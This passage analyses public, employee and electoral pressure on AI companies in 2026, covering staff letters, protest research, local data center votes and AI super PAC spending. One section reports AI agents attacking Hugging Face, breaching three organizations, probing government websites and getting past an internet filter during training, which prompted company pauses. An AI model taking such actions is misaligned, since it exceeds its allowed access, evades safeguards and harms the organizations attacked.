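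A similar effort in 2026 was less successful, failing to prevent OpenAI's deal with the military. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to resist the military's demands for looser limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The largest staff letter about AGI came on July 28, 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter's website listed 1,171 signatories (*Pacing the Frontier* (2026)), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief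 scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

By Lohmann's reasoning, this letter should carry more weight than a larger petition, because many of its signatories own shares in companies that a slowdown could hurt. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. His reason resembles Tristan Harris's argument about the public, but applies to engineers.

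But the letter did not put pressure on the companies in the way the Maven campaign had. Nobody threatened to resign, and the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saying that many signatories "don't want a pause". Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded with supportive posts, which The Business Times quotes in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", while Anthropic cited its own research from June. The letter is therefore better described as a joint request to Washington from employees and their bosses. Some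 signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to "pace the frontier" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their wording resembles that of the staff letter, but they cite the alarming behavior of recent models as their reason. They also want the companies to start coordinating on their own, while the employees want the government to make coordination possible.

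### Why the companies paused in August and September

In the summer of 2026, AI companies stopped some of their work, as protesters had been demanding since the spring, but they gave security failures as the reason. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios, which later described the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic announced its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. The Press Trust of India covered the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

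| Announced | Company | What it paused | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | For two weeks, some training of its latest models for release | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August 31 | Anthropic | For several weeks, outside hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Its models breached three organizations |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter |

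The Associated Press linked the September pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but those were also security failures.

The details support the companies' explanation, though companies have a motive not to credit protesters because doing so would encourage more protests. Each pause came after a breach, and none came soon after a large march. The companies stopped the activities that had gone wrong and planned to restart them once they had better controls. Stop the AI Race had asked companies to make a pause depend on their rivals, but none did. Public anger may have made the companies more anxious to avoid a second breach, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

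### What research says about effective protest

Activists often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no government has withstood a campaign in which 3.5% of the population actively took part. The figure comes from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. In Britain it is about 2.4 million, which is 2,400 times even the TASS count for November's march. QuitGPT's 4.5 million claimed supporters also fall far short, because Chenoweth counted people who took part in observable events, not those who signed a petition or followed an account.

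The 3.5% figure may not apply to AI companies. It comes from campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Such campaigns often succeed when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, which is more likely when their relatives are in the crowd. An AI company doesn't depend on the public's obedience in this way, so the closest equivalent would be a mass refusal by its engineers. Very few campaigns have reached 3.5%, and those that did may have been so popular that they would have won with fewer people. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that the figure is a rule of thumb, not a law, and identified two exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising. Most successful campaigns were smaller than 3.5%, so a movement that doesn't reach it can still succeed.

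A study of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, is more relevant to protest in a democracy. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2013) compared places where it rained on April 15, 2009, the day of the movement's first large coordinated rallies, with similar places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so the rallies probably caused the later differences. The dry places had stronger local movements and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their representatives voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced more than one additional vote. The rallies worked by recruiting people who then organized and voted, which suggests judging an AI march partly by what the marchers do in the following year.

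Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in experiments that disruptive actions such as blocking a highway reduced support for the movement that used them, even though activists expected them to attract attention. But Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that when one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group with the same goal. If both findings apply to AI protests, StopAI could be making itself less popular while increasing support for PauseAI.

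In April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and two other people reportedly shot at Altman's door two days later. Jasmine Sun reported on jasmi.news that the first attacker had joined PauseAI's online chat and written about extinction, but the motive for the shooting was unknown when she wrote. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman, as did most of his critics in AI safety. The same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

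Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, shows how violence can damage a cause. Counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. These protests were especially effective at winning coverage of civil rights when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, newspapers wrote more about crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests on that year's presidential election. He estimated that they probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to decide the election.

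Those protests involved crowds in many cities, so Wasow's estimates don't apply to attacks by a few individuals. His explanation could still hold, because journalists covering a firebomb have less room for the marchers' demands. The attacks also give the companies a reason to treat peaceful protesters as a security problem.

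## Local votes on data centers

Voters in some American towns can stop an AI company from building a data center, though no march or petition can force one to stop training a model. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, going against the industry in 40. Many of these results are legally binding, but each applies to a single community, and people who opposed data centers seldom gave AGI as the reason.

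### Why data centers

Most AI development happens out of sight, but a data center is a large building in a known location, and its owner usually needs a local government's permission to build it. If zoning rules reserve the site for farming, elected officials have to change them first, normally in public. Once it opens, the data center uses electricity and often water that its neighbors also depend on, and its cooling systems and generators make noise.

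*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) attributes the growing demand for data centers to cryptocurrency and cloud storage as well as AI. Supporters say data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. In Ohio, a Chamber of Commerce foundation puts past and planned investment in data centers at $40 billion through 2030, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

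According to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), the opposition has roots in Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight. They wanted cleaner air and a say in whether such a facility should be in their community at all.

Small electorates weaken Mancur Olson's free-rider problem, because one person's effort counts for more. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people, 40 signatures were enough to put a measure on the ballot, so a resident who collected a dozen had nearly a third of the signatures needed.

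### From a proposed site to a vote

Developers often plan data centers confidentially. In Lewiston, Maine, city councilors learned of a $300 million data center six days before they were due to vote on it, according to 404 Media. In Wiscasset, another Maine town, officials dropped a $5 billion project after residents learned that the officials had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer. In Harwood, construction began less than a month after residents found out about the project, The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports.

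The first formal decision is usually about zoning. Residents can speak at a hearing, and then the council votes. If it approves the project, opponents may be able to petition for a referendum, in which voters can overturn the council's decision. They can also use an initiative to propose a new rule, such as a limit on the size of data centers.

Many petitions fail before anyone votes. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several from the first months of the year:

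| Place | Signatures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Ohio | 1,529 filed, 1,122 needed | Went to a vote in November |
| Frederick County, Maryland | 21,029 valid, 15,611 needed | Election board accepted the petition |
| Joplin, Missouri | About 2,800 filed, about 5,000 needed | Failed |
| Marana, Arizona | About 2,800 filed | Clerk rejected them because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land |

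In Independence, Missouri, opponents wanted a vote on tax incentives for a data center, but a judge ruled that the law did not allow one. In Mason, Michigan, the council avoided a vote by repealing the ordinance that petitioners had challenged. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the ordinance again at its next meeting.

A council can also impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, without waiting for a petition. A 91-day moratorium in Sanford, Maine, stalled a proposal for a 1,000-acre site, according to News From The States. A moratorium gives officials time to write permanent rules, but it expires if they do nothing.

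Developers have several ways to respond. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) advises them to check whether their approvals are already final. State law often protects a project with final approval from later rules, which gives developers a reason to move quickly. They can also redesign a project to use less power from the grid, or offer the community a better deal. Some go to court, as in Marana, where a property company sued the town after the clerk refused to let the petition's sponsors withdraw it.

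In Monterey Park, California, the investment firm HMC StratCap withdrew its data center proposal in March, and voters banned data centers in the city in June. A local campaigner quoted in Governing said the vote still mattered because future councils cannot overturn the ban, even if developers pay for friendly candidates.

### The results of November 3

Ballotpedia and CNBC both counted 41 measures. The table combines figures from Ballotpedia's analysis, as reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026).

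| Result | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Partial ban approved | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Six-month moratorium approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning, voter approval or other conditions approved | 5 | Mainly Ohio |
| Advisory statement of opposition approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Proposal favorable to data centers defeated | 13 | Illinois, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio |
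| Stricter review defeated | 1 | North Dakota |

At least eight of the 41 proposals were advisory, including six that were defeated, so officials may ignore the results. Most of the partial bans prohibit data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, which allows ordinary data centers but blocks the much larger ones built for AI. Critics say these thresholds have no clear technical basis, according to National Law Review.

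Other trackers found more measures than Ballotpedia did. Data Centers on the Ballot listed 45, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and Redbud Consulting found at least 45. They may have included small towns that Ballotpedia missed. Ballotpedia lists three moratoriums in Maine, while O'Connor (2026), in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, reports seven, and that difference would be enough to explain the gap. Ohio's total also depends on what counts as a data center measure. WVXU lists 21, not counting the recall votes in which voters in Piqua removed three city commissioners and voters in Urbana removed their mayor.

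The industry's one victory came in Harwood, where voters rejected, 325 to 105, a measure that would have required independent review and a public hearing for any large development. The result was not simply a vote for data centers, since the measure was not limited to them and would not have affected the one already under construction. The mayor said the measure would have been a financial burden on a small city, and a councilman feared that the developer would try to take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the city. The organizer blamed the defeat on official opposition, a lack of money and the wording on the ballot.

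Ohio's results suggest that Harwood was less unusual than it looks. Three Ohio measures that added a review or a public vote for large developments of any kind passed with 53% to 60% of the vote. The state's 11 full or partial bans on data centers all got more support, from 61% to 82%. Ohio voters were apparently more willing to ban data centers than to make all large projects harder to build.

Capital B repeats a claim by the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If this is even roughly true, it is good evidence that public attention can beat money, as the awakening argument requires. But the group is on one side of the fight, and the industry did not contest every vote; nobody formally opposed the ban in Monterey Park, for example. Organizers also tend to seek votes where they expect to win, so 40 victories out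 of 41 do not show how the rest of the country would vote.

### Claims about Ohio and Maine

Some reports described these local votes as statewide. The Conversation's election article (2026) referred to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, but neither state held a statewide vote on such a measure. All of Ohio's measures were local, and the campaign group Conserve Ohio had decided in June to aim for a statewide ban in 2027 instead, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* (2026).

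Local bans in Urbana and Piqua, Ohio, were narrower than some coverage suggested. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes them as outright bans, but according to WVXU, Urbana banned only data centers above 7.5 megawatts and Piqua only those above 25 megawatts. The vote shares WVXU reported were unofficial, and Ohio's counties had until November 24 to certify the results.

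The Maine error seems to have grown in stages. The town of Peru approved a moratorium by 578 votes to 182, or 76%, according to results from the town's website reported in Budion's *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*. Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers* gives the same percentage and wording for all of Oxford County, which includes Peru. The Conversation then applied the claim to the whole state.

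Reporters also disagree about North Berwick, Maine. O'Connor says 78% of voters there approved a permanent ban, while Budion says a ban on data centers larger than 25,000 square feet failed by 738 votes to 1,698. Even if one of them swapped "yes" and "no", the figures would not match, because the winning side got 70% in Budion's count. Ballotpedia's list includes at least one partial ban in Maine, which supports O'Connor if that entry is North Berwick. If Budion is right, the industry won at least two votes that day.

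### Why people oppose data centers

In national polls from 2026, roughly two thirds to three quarters of respondents opposed a local data center. Gallup found that about 71% of adults were opposed, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026). An August survey published by Heatmap found 75% opposed, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In September, Quinnipiac found that 72% of voters would oppose one.

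Two Ohio polls from October found different levels of support for limiting data centers. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to Trapnell. In an Ohio Northern University poll, 55% opposed data centers in their community and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on power use, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A temporary ban may be easier to support because it sounds reversible.

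Fewer polls ask people why they oppose data centers. An August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in The Conversation by the researchers who ran it, found that 65% opposed data centers in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, people most often mentioned the environment (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI or its industry (13%), and utility costs (10%). If those shares refer to opponents, about 85 people mentioned distrust of AI or its industry, or 8% of everyone surveyed.

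Far more opponents cited electricity costs in Quinnipiac's March poll, but they chose from a list. An open question tends to record only the reasons that come to mind first, so more people may distrust AI than the 13% who volunteered that reason.

Other evidence suggests that opinions about AI do matter. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Someone who tolerates noise from a hospital because they value its work might not tolerate it from a building that runs chatbots. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for wider debates about the future.

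This makes the votes partly a judgment on the AI industry, but not on AGI. None of the measures was about AGI, and a voter who wanted companies to build it quickly, but in another county, could have supported every ban. O'Connor reports that some Maine voters did not know their town was voting on data centers until they reached the polls.

The conditions politicians propose also have little to do with AGI. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a moratorium under which companies would have to cover all utility costs and employ only union labor, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. Neither condition would limit what models a company could train.

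### The effect on AI development

Local opposition was holding up projects well before November 2026. The tracking project Data Center Watch found that opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous ten months, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). These totals exaggerate the loss because they combine cancelled projects with postponed ones. They include a $17 billion project near Atlanta because the county had imposed a 180-day moratorium. The number of proposed data centers was also growing fast, so people had more to oppose.

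The November measures will mostly affect future projects. In Ohio, data centers already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU. National Law Review notes that sites with approvals and power may become more valuable as new ones get harder to develop. The votes could therefore give companies that built early, including the largest AI companies, an advantage over newer competitors.

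Many of the restrictions are also in places where nobody planned to build much. Most of Maine's moratoriums were precautions, often in small towns unlikely to see a large project. None of Ohio's local measures covers the campus where OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of capacity, as much as 320 data centers at the 25-megawatt limit. SoftBank and SB Energy are developing that campus with the US Department of Energy.

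Texas could matter much more because it accounts for roughly a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate that Free Press Journal relays from Reuters. In 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some, and that the state had to shut down its automatic permit system. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, called his pause one "in name only" and has promised a moratorium on construction.

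The trackers count measures rather than megawatts, so their totals do not show what share of the country's planned capacity the votes affect. A strict Texas moratorium could block about a quarter of that capacity, but developers could move their projects. If half of the blocked capacity went to other states, the country would lose about an eighth of its planned total. Some projects might also go abroad. Days after the election, President Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, which suggests he takes the possibility seriously but does not show that many companies are planning it.

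A company with too few chips could limit chatbot use to protect its training runs, so a shortage of computing power would not necessarily slow AGI first.

Statewide rules would be harder to avoid than local ones. MultiState counts 23 states where citizens can put measures on the ballot. Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment would ban data centers above 25 megawatts statewide. In Massachusetts, a citizen has filed a measure for 2028 that would require two thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a permit. Maine may act sooner. Its legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to save a project in the town of Jay that later fell through. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban, according to O'Connor.

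## AI in the 2026 United States elections

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, the same day as the local votes on data centers. The election was the largest test so far of public concern about AI against the industry's money. Democrats won both chambers, and the main industry-funded group lost most of the close races it entered. But high prices and an unpopular president could explain most of that result without AI. The main group calling for stricter rules also got about half of its money from an AI company.

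### How much AI mattered to voters

In the national exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56% (Walters, 2026, *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*). About 90% said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption (CBS News, 2026). In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, a slim majority called corruption crucial, about half said so of high prices, and only about a quarter said so of AI (AP, *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*).

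Pollsters get high figures like these when they ask about each issue separately, because voters can call any number of issues important. Suppose a voter can barely afford groceries, thinks the government is corrupt and dislikes the data center planned down the road. She can call all three a major factor, then name groceries when asked which matters most. If every voter were like her, 100% would call data centers a major factor and nobody would name them as the top issue.

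Surveys from before the election show the same pattern. Pew asked voters to rate 16 issues (Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026), and had earlier asked them to name a single issue in their own words (Pew Research Center, 2026). AP and NORC asked about priorities for the next Congress (AP, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). The New York Times and Siena University asked what would decide people's votes, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026).

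| Survey (2026) | What voters had to do | AI | Economy or prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit poll, November | Rate each issue as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major | About 90% |
| Pew, October | Rate each issue's importance to their vote | 44% very important | 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Rate each goal for the next Congress | About 40% high priority | About 80% |
| Pew, July | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% | 29% |
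| Times/Siena, September | Name the issue that would matter most to their vote | Under 1% | Far ahead of AI |

Even when Pew asked people to rate 16 issues, AI came only eleventh. In a Gallup ranking cited in the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), AI and data centers came tenth of 11, ahead of only climate change.

Ratings and rankings of AI's importance don't show how many votes it changed. A voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and corruption, might still choose a candidate because of it if she thinks the parties are equally bad on the other two. A lifelong Democratic voter might call AI crucial and vote the same way he always has. According to CBS News, most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

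Figures for individual states also give reason to doubt that campaigning on data centers made many more people care about the issue. The Cato Institute, which favors light regulation, reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Leading Democrats in Ohio and Texas had made data centers central to their campaigns, yet the figures in those two states are almost the same as the national one. The campaigns may still have changed which candidate these voters chose.

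### Whether the backlash was overstated

At the end of 2025, some Democratic politicians and strategists wanted their party to publicly and firmly oppose AI. The journalist Eric Levitz disagreed in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025). The best reason to think he was right is that voters gave AI low priority. Many professionals in Washington also expected AI to matter little. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in spring 2026 and found that 6% thought AI and data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at Eurasia Group, predicted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) that AI would be "background music" that amplified people's economic worries.

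The issue rankings support Levitz, but politicians' behavior does not. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explained in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) why legislators worry about opinions that voters are not yet acting on. A challenger can run ads that turn a vague dislike into a reason to vote against the incumbent, so careful incumbents avoid giving challengers material for such ads.

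Campaigns had plenty of material on data centers because opinion was so one-sided. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centers nearby, and only 8% liked them. Even among people who planned to vote Republican, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. A politician who supported a data center could therefore lose some votes and had very few to gain.

Several politicians changed course before the election. Egger describes in *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* how Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had welcomed the industry, halted new data center projects, and how Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, another former supporter, made approvals harder. After the election, Gavin Newsom of California, a likely presidential candidate who had been reluctant to regulate AI strictly, published a long report in favor of strict regulation.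 Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending.

So Levitz was probably right that few people would vote mainly on AI, but an issue can change what politicians do without many such voters. Most of these changes were about data centers, though, and only Newsom's was about AI itself.

### How the AI super PACs work

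A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, such as on ads praising a candidate, and raise unlimited sums to do so, but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, wants one national AI framework instead of differing state laws. Its money comes mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The super PAC funds two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It sent each of them $10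 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors.

Voters who see the network's ads may not realize that AI companies' backers paid for them. One of its first ads supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the ad called him a Trump conservative and mentioned "American technology investment" but not AI. The network borrowed this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024. But *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) points out that few Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas AI was already angering many people. Leading the Future therefore had to work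 in public and could not rely, as Fairshake could, on what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

It can also be hard to find out where the money goes. The Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

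Public First, the main rival, supports transparency rules for the leading AI companies, export controls on advanced chips, and the states' right to make their own AI laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group. It has a similar structure, with a nonprofit, a super PAC for each party, and a third for both. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026, and later provided about half of the $80 million it had raised, according to Scripps News (2026).

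Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, started in June 2026 to oppose candidates the industry supports. It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### What the groups spent

Published totals for these groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its FEC filings show about $50 million raised in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which matches the total of more than $75 million in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The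 other $65 million probably consisted of promises and of donations to the nonprofit, which do not appear in the super PAC's filings. Promised money does not always arrive. Brockman, for example, decided against giving another $25 million that he had promised.

Spending totals vary in the same way. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. Its spending for and against particular candidates came to about $35 million by October 26, if we add the $27.4 million that UA.News reported for primaries to the $7.4 million that The Intercept found in FEC records for the general election (summarized in HR NEWS, 2026). Newsweek's total of $29 million for pro-AI groups, relayed by Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026), relies on earlier filings and leaves out nonprofits.

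| Leading the Future | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own claim, April | $140 million | Money raised, apparently including promises and the nonprofit |
| FEC filings, to March | $75 million | Money the super PAC had received |
| Bloomberg, November | $54 million | All known spending on the midterms |
| FEC filings, to October 26 | $35 million | Spending for or against particular candidates |

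Public First says it spent more than $63 million. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by Public First and Leading the Future combined. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $23 million for Public First, which had spent another $1.1 million on the general election by October 26. More than half of the spending Public First claims therefore does not appear as direct support for candidates or attacks on them. Issue ads by its nonprofit and payments to other committees, such as $3 million to one that supported Scott Wiener in California, could account for much of the difference.

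These are large sums for single-issue groups, but other donors spent far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times what the two AI networks together say they spent or appear to have spent, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

Walters reports that Democrats spent more than $100 million on ads accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies, nearly twice as much as Leading the Future's $54 million. Because a major party paid to make voters aware, the midterms were not simply a contest between an aware public and rich companies.

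### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 (85%) won. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when Bloomberg published these counts. Leading the Future may have had a higher win rate because it spent its money better, or because it backed more candidates who would have won anyway.

Two groups whose money had no influence could easily have produced these results. Suppose one such group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a three-in-eight chance. It should expect 38 wins among the safe candidates and three among the others, for a total of 41 out of 48, which is exactly Leading the Future's record. If another such group supports 17 candidates with even chances, it should expect eight or nine wins and has almost a one-in-three chance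 of getting at least 10.

Nobody can directly observe how many of the winners would have lost without the money, but results in close races give a better idea than the overall win rate. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, and that it gave most of its money to candidates who already expected to win. Its losing candidates included Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who each had over $500,000 in support.

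Giving to safe candidates can make sense, because a donor who wants a sympathetic hearing next year may prefer a certain winner to a promising challenger. But a donation doesn't guarantee that the candidate will side with the donor. The network spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids".

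### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI took place in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. In November 2025 Leading the Future named him its first target. Weigel wrote at the time that Bores wasn't close to being the front-runner, and that becoming the industry's first enemy had helped him stand out in a crowded field.

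Think Big later spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million to support him, or $15 million according to Bloomberg. According to The Intercept, the two networks' spending on Bores made up 42% of their primary spending nationwide.

Bores lost on June 23. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to fellow assembly member Micah Lasher's 39.1%. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf. In his concession speech, Bores said the "AI oligarchs" had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" (WYSU, 2026).

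The effect of the AI money is unclear. The margin was about four points, so $8 million in hostile ads could have made the difference. But AI groups spent more helping Bores than opposing him, and Lasher, with his endorsements, might have won by more if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race. The Intercept wrote that many observers thought the attacks had raised Bores's standing, though the $13 million in friendly ads might also have raised it.

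Leading the Future's attack on Bores clearly hurt the network. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew his planned second donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. For OpenAI's staff, the withdrawal was a more concrete success than the letter that failed to stop the company's military contract. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

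If the aim was to frighten other legislators, it does not seem to have worked either. Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a House seat in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won Colorado's 8th District, which a Republican had carried by less than a point in 2024. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Public First supported both men. State legislators considering an AI law can now see that two of the three lawmakers best known for writing such laws won seats in Congress, although Rutinel also benefited from running as a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

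### The South Carolina Senate race

Industry money failed most visibly in South Carolina. Senator Lindsey Graham died in July, a few weeks after winning the Republican nomination for another term. His sister Darline Graham, a state official who had never held elected office, was appointed to his seat and then won a special primary with President Trump's support. Her Democratic opponent was Annie Andrews, a pediatrician. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and no Democrat had won a Senate election there in 28 years.

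Graham said in a debate that "we need to build data centers", while Andrews wanted to pause approvals for two years, according to the Korean news agency Newspim. As the race tightened, American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to support Graham. Other reports give $4.1 million or $4.5 million, probably because they used earlier filings or counted fewer committees. CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* reports that the main Republican super PAC for Senate races added $5 million.

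Opponents used the support against her. A Democratic group said in an ad that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews had 50.6% of the vote when The Associated Press declared her the winner, and Graham had 46.5% in later figures.

Local reporters explained the result without mentioning AI. In *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years*, Wilson and Adcox (2026) describe a Republican feud over Trump's choice of candidate. Supporters of the defeated Ralph Norman urged conservatives to write in his name, and Norman's son endorsed Andrews. Graham had also failed to answer a debate question about Taiwan and said national security was "not my thing". Andrews talked mostly about health care and about ending the war with Iran to lower gas prices.

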